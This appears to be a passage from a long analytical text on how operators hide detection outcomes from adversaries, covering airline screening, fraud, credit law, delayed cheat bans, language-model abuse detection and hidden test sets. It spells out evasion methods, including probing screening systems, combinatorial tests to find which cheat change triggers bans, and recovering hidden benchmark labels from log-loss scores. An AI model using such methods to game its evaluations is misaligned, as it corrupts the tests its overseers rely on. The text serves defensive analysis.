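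Their figures for one detector give some idea of how much keeping it secret helps. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knew the classifier but not the detector fooled the classifier and evaded the detector at most about 13% of the time. An attacker who knew both succeeded about 25% of the time. Secrecy therefore roughly halved the attacker's success rate, but the 25% figure assumes complete knowledge of the detector, which is more than an attacker would learn from a series of "don't know" replies.

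This advice is awkward to follow because a system that detects an attack should respond to it. Miller and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should pull over and that a clinic should repeat the scan, but an attacker can see both responses. They also consider a "don't know" option essential when a system controls access to a building. An operator can respond without revealing the detection by using a refusal that the system also gives for other reasons. "Access denied" can follow either an unfamiliar face or a doctored photograph, and a declined payment can follow either a high fraud score or a tampered record. Where the model would not normally refuse, as in sorting photographs by species, the system could return the class it would have given and alert staff privately.

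Choosing defences at random can keep even an insider from knowing which one an input will face. Miller and colleagues propose installing several defences and randomly selecting one for each input. If there are four and an altered input gets past only one of them, a single attempt succeeds a quarter of the time. The attacker can submit more versions, so random selection makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it, and it works best when the attacker has few attempts.

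Query limits create that condition. OWASP recommends capping queries per user and also across all users, in case attackers share the work. If the operator can't reliably identify users, it can cap queries by network address or device instead. The limits are meant to slow down experiments and give staff time to notice them.

How well a cap on queries works depends on how many the attack needs. At three attempts a day, the ten-query search for the bank's cut-off amount described earlier would finish on the fourth day, while a membership attack that needs 2,500 queries per record would take more than two years. Guessing a security code by trying all 1,000 values would take most of a year, unless the attacker spreads the guesses over many shops, in which case only the bank that issued the card can count them all. Some systems also can't tolerate delays. A bank can't hold up a card payment because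 the cardholder has made many purchases, and OWASP warns against caps that would interfere with emergency dispatch or with fraud detection that has to answer at once.

### Visible checks and random checks

Hiding the reason for a decision is little use if the attacker can learn what he needs from the decision itself. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) makes this argument about CAPS, a computer system that selected airline passengers in the United States for extra screening. The government kept the profile secret, but passengers could tell they had been selected because staff unpacked their bags or sent them to a separate line. One frequent traveller, the Microsoft executive Charles Simonyi, worked out after several trips that security was tight only for him.

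A terrorist group could probe a passenger-screening system by sending members on harmless flights and noting who got through without extra screening. It would then give the real mission to someone who had repeatedly avoided the extra screening. The members already know the true label, because they know their own intentions, so they use each harmless flight as a query to learn the system's decision.

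Chakrabarti and Strauss compare two systems that each give 8% of passengers extra screening. One selects all 8% at random. The other selects 6% by profile and 2% at random. They assume that extra screening catches an armed terrorist 75% of the time and ordinary screening 25% of the time. Under random selection, the chance of catching him is

$$0.08 \times 0.75 + 0.92 \times 0.25 = 0.29.$$

With the profile, it depends on the probability $C$ that the profile picks him out:

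$$0.02 \times 0.75 + C \times 0.75 + (0.98 - C) \times 0.25 = 0.26 + 0.5\,C.$$

The profile is better than random selection if $C$ is above 6%. A profile that recognised 60% of terrorists would catch 56% of them, nearly twice as many as random selection. But for a member who has passed often enough to be sure that the profile ignores him, $C$ is zero and the chance falls to 26%. (Chakrabarti and Strauss call this four points worse than random selection, but their own figures make it three.)

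The real distribution of risk scores was secret, so the study simulated several, with 7,000 attacks for each combination of distribution and number of test flights. In every distribution, the profile did worse than random selection once the group required four unflagged flights before an attack. A more accurate profile made little difference, because the group only had to find one member the profile missed.

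Random selection resists this because each draw is independent of the others. A passenger who isn't searched today has the same 8% chance of being searched tomorrow. Adding a few random checks to a profile, however, does little to hide who matches it. Suppose that half the group's members match the profile, and that the system searches everyone who matches plus 2% of the rest. A member whom staff search can be 98% sure that he matches. The group is looking for someone who doesn't match, and any member whom staff don't search is certain to be one.

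To make that second signal less reliable, the system has to let some people who match through without the extra search. If it searches only 80% of them, a member who isn't searched can be just 83% sure that he doesn't match. After three flights without a search, he can be 99% sure. The operator has let a fifth of its suspects skip the extra search, and the group has had to buy two more plane tickets.

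Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, reply that probing can also put an attacker off. They imagine a lone terrorist who faces a 60% chance of extra screening, which would catch him 85% of the time. Ordinary screening would catch him 20% of the time. He will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. Without a test flight, he puts that chance at

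$$0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.80 = 41\%$$

and goes ahead. If he takes a test flight first, there is a 60% chance that staff search him. He then knows that an attack would succeed only 15% of the time, and gives up. In the other 40% of cases he attacks and succeeds 80% of the time. His overall chance of success is 32%, so the information has made the airport safer.

This result assumes that the attacker acts alone. If two members of a group take test flights and the system judges them independently, the chance that at least one gets through unsearched is 64%, and the group's chance of success rises to 51%, higher than without testing. Martonosi and Barnett doubt that a system would judge members of one group independently, since intelligence services may know that they are connected. If the system flagged either both or neither, the group's chance of success would stay at 32%. The result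 also assumes that the attacker is easily deterred. One who would accept a 15% chance of success would attack whatever the test flight showed.

Card fraud is closer to the situation *Carnival Booth* describes. A thief whose attempt fails loses one stolen number and runs little risk of arrest, and he may have hundreds of numbers to test. Deterrence matters more for someone who has to turn up in person or use his real name, such as a taxpayer considering a false deduction.

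Both papers conclude that improving ordinary screening may do more good than improving the profile. If ordinary screening caught 40% of terrorists instead of 25%, Chakrabarti and Strauss's random system would catch 42.8% overall, up from 29%. Because everyone goes through ordinary screening, it doesn't depend on hiding who has been selected.

### Laws that require silence

The law sometimes limits what operators can tell people. In the United States, banks must file a suspicious activity report with the government when they suspect that a transaction involves money laundering or certain other crimes. Under 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(2), as given in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013), a bank and its current and former staff and contractors may not tell anyone involved in the transaction that the bank has reported it. Treasury regulations go further and bar disclosure of any information that would reveal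 that a report exists.

The law keeps the bank's suspicion secret. That suspicion is different from the true label and, usually, from any decision the customer can see. A bank may report a transfer that it has allowed, and the transfer may turn out to be innocent. If the bank also closes the account, the customer may guess why. The bank can't confirm his guess, and because nobody may tell him about the accusation, he can't rebut it if he is innocent.

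Tax law comes closer to protecting labels. Under Section 6103(b)(2) of Title 26, no law requires disclosure of the standards used to select tax returns for audit, or of the data used to determine those standards, if the Treasury Secretary finds that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. The standards correspond to a model, and the data can include the results of past audits, which are true labels for returns. Someone who had both could look for the kinds of false return that auditors tend to miss, like the thief with a chargeback file and the bank's decisions.

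The banking law requires silence, while the tax provision lets the government refuse to disclose. The tax provision also doesn't hide the individual outcome. A taxpayer audited by the Internal Revenue Service knows about the audit and learns how much extra tax the auditor thinks she owes.

### Laws that require reasons

American lenders, by contrast, must explain their rejections. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she fell short of a qualifying score or failed its internal standards. The notice reveals the decision and something about the model, such as that a short credit history counted against her. It can't reveal the true label, which nobody knows for a rejected applicant.

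Regulation B generally does not count a refusal to authorise a card transaction at the point of sale as an adverse action that requires such a notice. A shop can therefore decline a card without giving a reason, while a bank that refuses the same person a mortgage has to give its reasons. The distinction also makes sense for security, because a thief can test a card many times in an afternoon, whereas a mortgage applicant makes few applications and gives her name on each.

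In the European Union, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this provision in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which involved a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It might be adequate to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

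That suggestion gives the applicant nearly what an evasion attacker wants. "You would have passed with one fewer missed payment" tells her where the boundary between acceptance and refusal lies, at least near her own case, without her having to probe for it. Whether this does any harm depends on how easily she can falsify the data. She can't easily invent a better payment history, but she could understate her rent. Under the court's ruling, a company that objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case. National law can't replace this weighing with a blanket exclusion.

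Article 15 can also entitle people to see the label. It gives them access to the personal data that an organisation holds about them, including a note on a customer's file that she committed fraud. National exemptions, such as those for criminal investigations, may block such a request, but a company in the EU can't assume that a recorded label is confidential just because it wants to keep it secret.

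Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that removes or demotes a user's content, or suspends the account, to send that user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The service must give the facts behind the decision and disclose whether it used automated means. The duty does not apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", or spam. A spammer who received a reason for each of ten thousand deleted posts could use those reasons to learn how the filter works.

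The exception relies on a judgement that may be wrong, because the service has to decide what is spam before it decides whom to notify. If the filter mistakes a small shop's advertisements for spam, the shop may get no statement of reasons, and it may not discover that anything has happened if the service has only demoted its posts.

### What silence costs the people judged

In the payment example, 99 of the 179 declined payments were genuine. If those customers see only "declined", they don't know whether to retype a number, call the bank or give up. Stripe's general advice for an unexplained decline is to contact the bank that issued the card. That may not help if Stripe's own fraud model or the shop's block list stopped the payment, because the bank never refused it and may have nothing to tell the customer.

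The operator also loses information, because most of its evidence about wrongly declined payments has to come from customers. A customer who knows that the bank suspected fraud can tell it that the payment was hers, which gives the bank a label it would otherwise never get. But a customer who thinks the card reader was faulty will pay with another card and say nothing.

Outside auditors, such as regulators or researchers, need both decisions and true labels to measure errors. Suppose the bank tells them only that it declined 179 of 10,000 payments and that 100 of the 10,000 were fraudulent. At most 100 of the declined payments can have been fraudulent, so the bank wrongly declined between 79 and 179. It may have missed every fraud or none. Two banks with these totals could have very different models, and the auditors could not tell them apart or check whether one group of customers suffers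 more of the errors than another.

The bank can fix this without telling any thief about his case. It could give auditors the four counts in the table of frauds and genuine payments, declined and approved, or let vetted staff examine the files under a duty of confidence. Silence towards the person judged and silence towards an auditor are separate choices, and the arguments for the first mostly don't support the second. (Repeated aggregate scores can leak individual labels, a problem that belongs with hidden test sets.)

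### When secrecy makes the operator less accurate

Secrecy can also hurt the operator. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies applicants who change their details to get a favourable decision, for instance by opening extra credit cards to improve a credit score. These changes take effort and don't affect whether the applicant will repay. A lender can anticipate them and raise its approval threshold so that only people who deserve a loan will find it worthwhile to reach. This works if applicants know the threshold.

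For example, suppose that everyone with a natural score of 600 or more would repay, and that a loan is worth the effort of raising one's score by up to 20 points. The lender sets the bar at 620. Everyone between 600 and 620 raises their score to 620 and gets a loan. People below 600 would need to gain more than 20 points, so they don't try. The lender makes no mistakes, but it has made some good customers do unnecessary work.

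Now the lender hides the bar, and applicants guess that it is 619. Those between 600 and 619 climb to 619, and the lender refuses them. Those just below 620 think they have already passed and do nothing, so the lender refuses them too. Because of a one-point mistake, the lender loses every qualified applicant in the 20-point band. If they had guessed 621, the lender would have lost only those between 600 and 601, who would have given up. The rest would have climbed a point higher than necessary and got their loans.

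Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the lender's error rate when applicants respond to their estimate $\hat f$ of the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the true rule $f$:

$$\text{price} = \text{err}(f, \hat f) - \text{err}(f, f).$$

They also prove a condition under which secrecy must do harm. Let $E$ be the group of applicants whose result depends on whether the lender discloses the rule. Secrecy turns some of their correct results into errors and some of their errors into correct results, and the price is the first share minus the second. The second can't be larger than the error rate under disclosure, because secrecy can only correct errors that were there already. It follows that

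$$\text{price} \ge \Pr(E) - 2\,\text{err}(f, f),$$

so the price is positive whenever $E$ makes up more than twice that error rate. An accurate lender meets this condition easily. One that is wrong 16% of the time would need more than 32% of its applicants to be in $E$ before the proof applied, though secrecy could still hurt it below that level.

In a simulation with bell-shaped scores, the price was about 50 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few other people's results. It levelled off at about 30 points when they had seen around 100, even though their estimates of the rule were nearly right by then. This can happen for the reason given in the example above, since about 48% of the simulated population fall in the band that a slight underestimate wipes out.

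Ghalme and colleagues then used 20,222 records from Prosper, an American lending website. Keeping the rule secret raised the classifier's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples to learn from, and still by about 4 points when each had 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have succeeded under an open rule failed under the secret one. Applicants with few social connections fared worst because they had fewer results to learn from. One applicant would have qualified on her real details, but nearly everyone she knew had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and was refused.

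The "true" labels in the Prosper experiment are the website's own risk scores, divided into two classes, rather than records of who repaid, so the experiment measures how well the lender reproduces a score. Applicants in the model study other people's results, train a classifier on them and make the easiest change it recommends. Real applicants are presumably less systematic, which could make the measured effect larger or smaller.

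The comparison is also unfavorable to secrecy because the lender sets a stricter threshold to allow for applicants who know exactly where it is, then hides it without accounting for their not knowing it. Ghalme and colleagues call this lender optimistic. They show that a lender who could predict how applicants would respond to a hidden rule could learn a suitable one in the usual way, though they consider this less realistic. They also report cases in which secrecy makes the lender more accurate. If secrecy stopped people from gaming the rule at all, an ordinary classifier would be right 84% of the time on the Prosper data, about as often as the robust one with full disclosure.

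The result applies to lending, hiring and university admissions much more than to card fraud, since it requires honest people who adjust their details to meet the rule and fail because they can't see it. Hiding a fraud model keeps it from thieves, who adjust their payments to get past it, without causing such errors for people buying groceries, who don't.

The result is also relevant to per-case feedback, although the experiments hid the rule, not the outcomes. Applicants in the model learn the rule from decisions on other people's applications. A lender that hid those decisions too would leave applicants with fewer examples, and in both experiments hiding the rule did more harm when there were fewer examples. So generic replies that protect a payment system could make a lender's decisions worse.

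A lender can disclose part of its decision rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies a lender that may narrow down the possible rules, as long as what it says is true. It might announce, for example, that it ignores collateral. In one of the paper's examples, an unqualified applicant can disguise himself as qualified at a cost of three-quarters of what approval is worth to him. If he knows the rule, he does so and gets the loan. Suppose instead that the lender tells him only that it uses one of two rules. He thinks the two are equally likely, and the disguise would work under just one of them. The disguise now brings him half the value of approval on average, less than it costs, so he doesn't use it.

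The aim is to disclose enough about the rule for qualified people to meet it, but too little to make cheating worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best announcement is computationally intractable in general, though it becomes manageable if applicants initially consider all possible rules equally likely. The lender in their model must also know what applicants believe and how hard it is for them to cheat, which few real lenders know. Still, a credit notice that gives the principal reasons for a refusal but leaves out the formula is a partial disclosure of this kind. It shows qualified applicants what to improve without revealing exactly how much a dishonest applicant would have to fake.

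## Delaying the release of labels

An operator that can't hide an outcome permanently can still delay its release. A delay makes outsiders wait to learn the result of each attempt but, unlike a cap on queries, doesn't limit how often they can try. The best-known examples come from online games, whose operators often leave a detected cheater's account open for a while, then close it along with thousands of others.

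### Natural and deliberate delay

Most label delay is natural. For example, a bank may wait months for a fraud report. Delay is deliberate when the operator already has the label, or enough evidence to act on, but withholds it.

Outsiders can't always tell whether a company delays bans to hide how it detects cheating or to check its evidence. In September 2026, 2K Games permanently banned a first batch of cheaters from its basketball game NBA 2K27. Lilly's *No Crying Foul* (2026) reports that the bans covered cheating since 26 August, about 30 days earlier. 2K said that it reviews every ban before applying it and gave no other reason for the wait, so it may have spent the month checking. PCGamesN's *As cheats improve, Arc Raiders dev Embark is fighting back* quotes Embark Studios, which makes the shooting game The Finals, as saying that it could detect cheating within minutes but collects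 data for longer to be confident. As a side effect, the cheater can learn little from the date of a ban about what gave him away.

In card fraud, the natural delay in getting labels favours the thief. If he changes his method every day and the bank waits three months for its labels, he can make about 90 changes before the bank can train on the first. An operator that deliberately delays releasing labels is trying to reverse this, so that it learns from a case before the outsider does.

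It only works for outcomes that can wait. A bank can't postpone telling a shop whether a payment went through, but it can postpone closing an account or sending a partner its list of confirmed frauds. (Delayed advertising reports and the late release of competition labels belong to later sections.)

### Rounds of trial and correction

Suppose someone sells software that aims a player's gun for him. When the game's operator starts detecting it, the seller changes the software, tries the new version on a spare account and waits to see whether the account survives. If the operator bans cheaters every day, he can complete 90 rounds of trial and correction in 90 days. If the operator saves its bans for a batch every 30 days, he can complete only

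$$\frac{90}{30} = 3.$$

Batching also makes it harder to tell which action the operator detected. With a fixed delay of 30 days, a ban on 17 May points to something the account did on 17 April. With a monthly batch, the cause could be anything the account did that month, and a seller who ran four versions on the same account can't tell which one failed. Operators can add to this uncertainty by using the generic messages described earlier. In *I've been VAC banned*, a help page for its games service Steam, Valve declines to tell banned players which program caused the ban.

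Batches leave cheaters in the game for less time than a fixed delay that allows the same number of rounds. If detections are spread evenly over the month, cheaters stay for an average of 15 extra days instead of 30.

However, a delay limits only the number of rounds, and a well-planned round can reveal a lot. Suppose the seller has made eight changes to a version that used to evade detection, and he knows exactly one of them triggers it. He numbers the changes 0 to 7 and tests three combinations at once, each on its own account.

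| Account | Changes it carries |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| B | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| C | 1, 3, 5, 7 |

Each change would produce a different pattern of bans. If the operator bans A and C but not B, the change that triggers bans is change 5, because it is the only one that A and C have and B doesn't. If the operator bans none of the three accounts, it is change 0. The next table compares this method with slower ones.

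| Method | Rounds needed | Time with daily bans | Time with 30-day batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time, one account per round | up to 7 | 7 days | 210 days |
| Halving the list, one account per round | 3 | 3 days | 90 days |
| Three combinations at once | 1 | 1 day | 30 days |

Each extra account doubles the number of changes the seller can distinguish, so ten accounts would be enough for 1,024. He still has to wait 30 days for the answer, and if his repair sets off a different check, he needs another round. Delay therefore helps less against an attacker who can list the possibilities in advance than against one whose next step depends on the last result.

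An operator can make each round less informative by adding errors to it. It could delay the ban on one flagged account in five, chosen at random, until the next batch, so that an account's survival no longer proves that a combination is safe. The seller can respond by running each combination on three accounts. The chance that the operator delays all three bans is then $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$, but the test needs nine accounts instead of three. Banning every account that shares a machine with a flagged one disrupts the test more. If any combination triggers detection in the three-account test, the seller loses all three accounts, and the pattern of bans falsely implicates change 7. To prevent this, he would need a separate machine for each account.

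Delay does little against the privacy attacks described earlier. If a patient's reaction to a drug becomes public a year late, an attacker can still use it to test whether her record was in the training data, as long as the same model is in use. A late list of the frauds a bank missed is less useful to a thief if the bank has since retrained its model, because the new model may catch them.

### Delayed bans in online games

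In a post about its strategy game StarCraft II, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Blizzard Explains How it Fights Cheating in StarCraft II*, Blizzard said it banned cheaters in waves to avoid tipping off the makers of cheating programs and to get the most from its detection work. Blizzard's *Overwatch Bans*, a 2021 post about another of its games, describes waves of bans covering tens of thousands of accounts, with around a thousand bans a week in between. The company also preferred not to announce new detections, so that it could catch people still using the cheats.

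Ban counts for Valve's games show a similar pattern. Tom's Hardware's *Valve Bans Nearly 100,000 Cheaters Over Two Days* reports that Valve banned 28,469 people on 18 July and 61,479 the next day, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 a day before and just over a dozen a day afterwards. The figures come from the tracking site SteamDB, which can't see every account.

Riot Games gives the fullest explanation in *Vanguard x VALORANT*, written by Chavez, a data engineer on Vanguard, the anti-cheat system for Riot's shooting game VALORANT. Chavez says the system often detects a cheater immediately, but an immediate ban would let cheat developers change their program, open a new account, see whether the account gets banned, and repeat. Delaying bans slows this process and keeps each detection method useful for longer. According to the gaming news site SiegeGG, Riot's chart shows a cheater playing 12 to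 15 matches before a ban.

Another Riot engineer, mirageofpenguins, describes the same policy for League of Legends in */dev*. He distinguishes the time Riot takes to write a detection for a new cheat from the time it takes to ban its users. Faster bans make cheat developers update sooner, which makes the next detection harder to write. After Riot brought Vanguard to the game, the number of games a cheater played before a ban fell from more than 45 to fewer than 10. He calls the remaining delay mostly deliberate.

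These figures don't measure what the delay achieves. Cheating in ranked League of Legends games fell to about one game in 200 over the same period, but Vanguard also blocks many cheats outright, and bans were getting faster. To measure the effect, a company would have to delay bans for some cheats and not for others, then compare how long each detection method kept working, and none of these companies reports doing so.

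Delay also can't protect a detection method that attackers can discover in another way. In 2014 Valve's president, Gabe Newell, described a check for cheats that contact a server to confirm that the customer has paid. GameWatcher (2014) quotes him as saying that Valve marked each matching player "for a future ban" and was banning 570 people as a result. The check was useful for only 13 days before cheat sellers moved to other methods. If the bans came later, as his wording suggests, they can't have revealed the check. Cheat developers can study anti-cheat software on their own computers, and PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell* reports that the public argument over this check began when a Reddit user posted lines of Valve's code. Besides delaying bans, Riot Games keeps its most sensitive detection on its own servers so that players can't inspect it.

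Banning cheaters in batches may also hurt the cheat seller's business. Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, claims in its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2025) that a large wave of bans against one seller's customers forced the seller offline again, shortly after it had returned from weeks of downtime. A seller can blame an occasional ban on the customer's carelessness, but that excuse is hard to make when many customers are banned at once. This is Activision's own claim about a seller it wants to discourage, though, and the detection in this case was quick.

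### When waiting is worth the cost

Every flagged account that stays open goes on doing damage. If each one costs the operator $\ell$ a day, $n$ accounts are affected and the average wait is $D$ days, the delay costs

$$\ell \times n \times D.$$

The benefit is that the detector catches more accounts before attackers get round it. For example, suppose a detector flags 20 cheating accounts a day, and each costs the operator £0.50 a day in honest players who leave. With immediate bans, the cheat seller gets round the detector after 10 days, by which time it has caught 200 accounts. With a 30-day batch, he learns nothing until day 30, and it catches 600. The delay costs

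$$£0.50 \times 600 \times 15 = £4{,}500.$$

If each account would otherwise have cheated for another 100 days, catching 400 more of them is worth £20,000, so the operator gains £15,500 by waiting.

The result depends heavily on how long the cheaters would have stayed, as the table shows.

| Further days each account would have cheated | Loss prevented by immediate bans | Loss prevented by a 30-day batch |
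|---|---|---|
| 100 | £10,000 | £25,500 |
| 20 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| 2 | £200 | £20 |

At 20 days, a third of the accounts in the batch have stopped cheating before their ban arrives, and at two days nearly all have. The cheaters are roughly in the position of a thief who spends what he can on a stolen card before the owner notices.

To be worthwhile, the delay must also make the detector last longer. If the seller gets round the detector in 10 days whether or not bans are delayed, perhaps by reading the code, the operator bans the same 200 accounts in a batch an average of 25 days later and loses £2,500. Once a batch of bans has revealed a detection method, the operator has little reason to keep delaying bans that use it. NetEase seems to have followed this reasoning in May 2026 with its game Marvel Rivals. VGC's *Marvel Rivals executes ‘immediate, targeted purge’ after cheating spikes following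 weekend update* (2026) reports that NetEase banned 485 accounts within days of a game update and then said it would immediately ban anyone using the same cheats.

Activision has put more emphasis on speed. It aims to ban cheaters within an hour, according to Dot Esports, a gaming news site. Between two test weekends for Call of Duty: Black Ops 6, it cut the number of games a cheater could finish before a ban from about ten to five. Announcing a detection publicly can also deter less determined cheaters. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2023) describes an announced detection for hardware that gives players an unfair advantage. Use of the devices fell by 59% within two weeks, though cheat makers immediately began looking for ways around the detection.

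### Who bears the cost of waiting

The calculation above counts only the operator's losses, but much of the harm from delay falls on other people. Chavez admits that some players have to lose to a cheater before Riot bans the account. He says Riot is building a feature called Ranked Rollback, which will restore the ranking points those players lost. Compensating people this way seems fair when the loss is small and the operator can reverse it, although it doesn't make up for the time they lost.

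Delaying a ban may hurt the owner of a stolen account, because the thief can use the account for longer before a ban alerts the owner. Riot eventually reverses 4% of its VALORANT cheating bans because someone else had taken over the account.

Some operators keep the cheater in the game but limit the harm he can do. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Progress Report* (2022) describes leaving detected cheaters in Call of Duty while the company studies their software. Meanwhile the game may weaken their bullets, take away their weapons or make honest players invisible to them. These measures reduce the harm cheaters do before they are banned, but they also help cheaters work out that they have been detected. Activision says that a cheater whose bullets do little damage eventually realises this. One whose gun disappears presumably realises it sooner. Either can then start a new test without waiting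 for the ban.

Decoys are less obvious to a suspected cheater. The game can show the suspect a copy of a real player that nobody else can see, and it moves convincingly enough that the suspect can't tell at first glance that it's fake. Activision also puts suspects in separate matches while it investigates them. PCGamesN's *228,000 Call of Duty cheaters have been banned* reports that these matches held less than 0.15% of players. Any innocent people among them have to play against cheaters until Activision clears them.

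An operator shouldn't delay a label for secrecy when waiting could cause serious harm that is hard to undo. A hospital that discovers a wrong diagnosis has to tell the patient, even if the correction would help someone study its model. A bank that knows a thief is using a card has to block it, even though the thief can then infer that he was detected. The bank could still delay other disclosures, such as a monthly report on which kinds of fraud it caught.

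### What late labels do to the defender's model

Deliberate delay needn't slow the operator's own training. A game company can train on its detections the same day and ban the accounts a month later. However, it has to wait longer for appeals, which might correct some of the labels. The wait matters little if mistakes are rare, and mirageofpenguins puts the rate of truly mistaken bans in League of Legends below one in 10,000. It would matter more to a bank that wrongly suspects many honest customers, because the bank would train for longer without their corrections.

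Natural delay hurts the model's accuracy more because the operator has no label to train on. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied models that keep learning from a stream of new data. At each step, the model receives new inputs without labels and the labels for inputs from $d$ steps earlier. Accuracy fell significantly when the delay was long. Techniques that also learn from the new unlabeled inputs did no better than training on the delayed labels alone.

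Csaba and colleagues' own method did better by choosing which old examples to train on. It searches the labelled examples in memory for those most similar to the newest inputs, and they report that it recovers the accuracy of a model trained without delay. This makes sense when new cases resemble some old ones. However, they were concerned with slow and costly labelling, not with an opponent. If a fraudster invents a new kind of fraud, there may be nothing similar in memory to train on.

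*Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) simulates label delay in a setting with attackers. The simulated company sells access to a language model and has to detect abusive customers, including competitors who try to copy the model. All the data are synthetic because no company has published real labelled records of such abuse. Lee suggests one reason is that such records would show attackers which behaviour detectors catch.

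In the simulation, investigators typically take 14 to 90 days to confirm a case. Lee chose the delays by hand to reflect how hard each type of attack is to spot. Attempts to overload the service come to light within a day. For copying, the median delay is about 90 days, and only 10% of sessions ever receive a label. Going by those settings, of 10,000 copying sessions about 14 would have a label after 30 days, 500 after 90 and 920 after 180. (The simulation adds some more by extending a verdict on one session to the rest of the account.)

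Lee trained a detector on labels that were late, incomplete and sometimes wrong, then evaluated it against three sets of labels. The score in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the same as the share of malicious sessions.

| Labels used for grading | Sessions labelled malicious | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| Late and sometimes wrong | 1.47% | 0.313 |
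| Late but confirmed by investigators | 0.70% | 0.609 |
| True labels, known only to the simulation | 3.22% | 0.993 |

The detector is the same in all three rows, so the low scores come from the labels. Nearly four in five malicious sessions have no confirmed label, so when the detector correctly flags one of them, the grading counts it as a false alarm. An operator that judged its detector by late labels might therefore replace a good one.

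Lee did not train a second detector on prompt, accurate labels, so the study doesn't measure how much late labels harm training. The score of 0.993 suggests they did little harm here, since the detector learned from poor labels and still identified almost every attack. But the simulation made detection easy, because each account sticks to one type of attack and the detector relies on some of the same patterns Lee used to generate the data. Late labels are much less harmful when new attacks look like old ones, and a real attacker has good reason to make them look different.

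A session from last week may look harmless only because nobody has finished investigating it. If the operator trains on it as a harmless example, the model learns to classify the newest attacks as harmless. To avoid this, Lee dropped sessions after day 320 of the simulated period. This keeps out the false labels but also leaves the newest attacks out of the training data.

Koskinas's *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record* reports that VALORANT had more cheaters over a holiday break, when Riot could not release updates. This gives a rough idea of what happens when a defence stops changing, but the increase can't be attributed to late labels alone, because the break stopped updates of every kind and more people may play during the holidays anyway.

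An operator can avoid some of the natural delay by creating cases whose labels it already knows. Activision does this for individual suspects with decoy characters that honest players can't see, so a suspect who reacts to one is almost certainly cheating. Riot had no data on console cheating before it released VALORANT on consoles, so its staff cheated in their own practice matches and recorded the results as ground truth. Riot issued the first bans within hours of the launch. Cheaters began adapting that same weekend, but by then Riot also had live data to train on.

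## Protecting hidden test labels from scores, leaks and the models under test

The host of a machine-learning competition keeps the true test labels secret but reports a score for each set of predictions a contestant submits. Publishers of benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, often do the same. Because the score depends on the labels, it reveals information about them, and a contestant who chooses predictions carefully can sometimes recover every label without looking at the inputs.

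### How a score reveals the labels

Many competitions score contestants by log-loss, which is $-\ln p$ averaged over the test cases, where $p$ is the probability the contestant gave to the true class. A lower score is better. Membership inference relies on the same $-\ln p$.

Suppose a test set has three cases, each with a true label of 0 or 1. A contestant submits 0.731, 0.881 and 0.982 as the probabilities that the labels are 1. He chose these numbers because their log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are 1, 2 and 4. Each case adds $-\ln p$ to the total loss if its label is 1, or $-\ln(1-p)$, which is larger by the log-odds, if its label is 0. The total is 0.458 when all three labels are 1. A label of 0 adds 1 to that total in the first case, 2 in the second and 4 in the third.

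| True labels | Added to the total | Reported log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.153 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.486 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0.819 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1.153 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 1.486 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 5 | 1.819 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 2.153 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 7 | 2.486 |

If the host reports 0.819, the contestant multiplies by three, subtracts 0.458 and gets 2. This result is possible only if the second label alone is 0, so the labels are 1, 0, 1. Neighbouring possible scores are a third apart, so the contestant could do this even if the host rounded the score to one decimal place.

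Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, get the same effect with prime numbers. For five cases, the contestant submits 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12. From the log-loss he can calculate the product of the probabilities he gave to the true labels. If the labels are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the product is

$$\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{5}{6} \times \frac{1}{8} \times \frac{11}{12} = \frac{165}{6912}.$$

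The denominator does not depend on the labels. Since $165 = 3 \times 5 \times 11$, and a number has only one set of prime factors, the second, third and fifth labels must be 1.

One submission of this kind could in principle reveal any number of labels, but because computers store numbers with limited precision, the single-submission attack was fully reliable only up to ten labels. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore targeted about five labels at a time. They recovered all 25,000 labels in a collection of film reviews with 5,000 submissions and 53 milliseconds of computation, and they did not try to minimise the number of submissions.

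### A perfect score without a classifier

Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, tried a similar attack in a real competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests. The competition offered $100,000 for a program that could sort cervical scans into three categories to guide treatment. In the first stage, contestants could submit five times a day and see their log-loss on all 512 test images.

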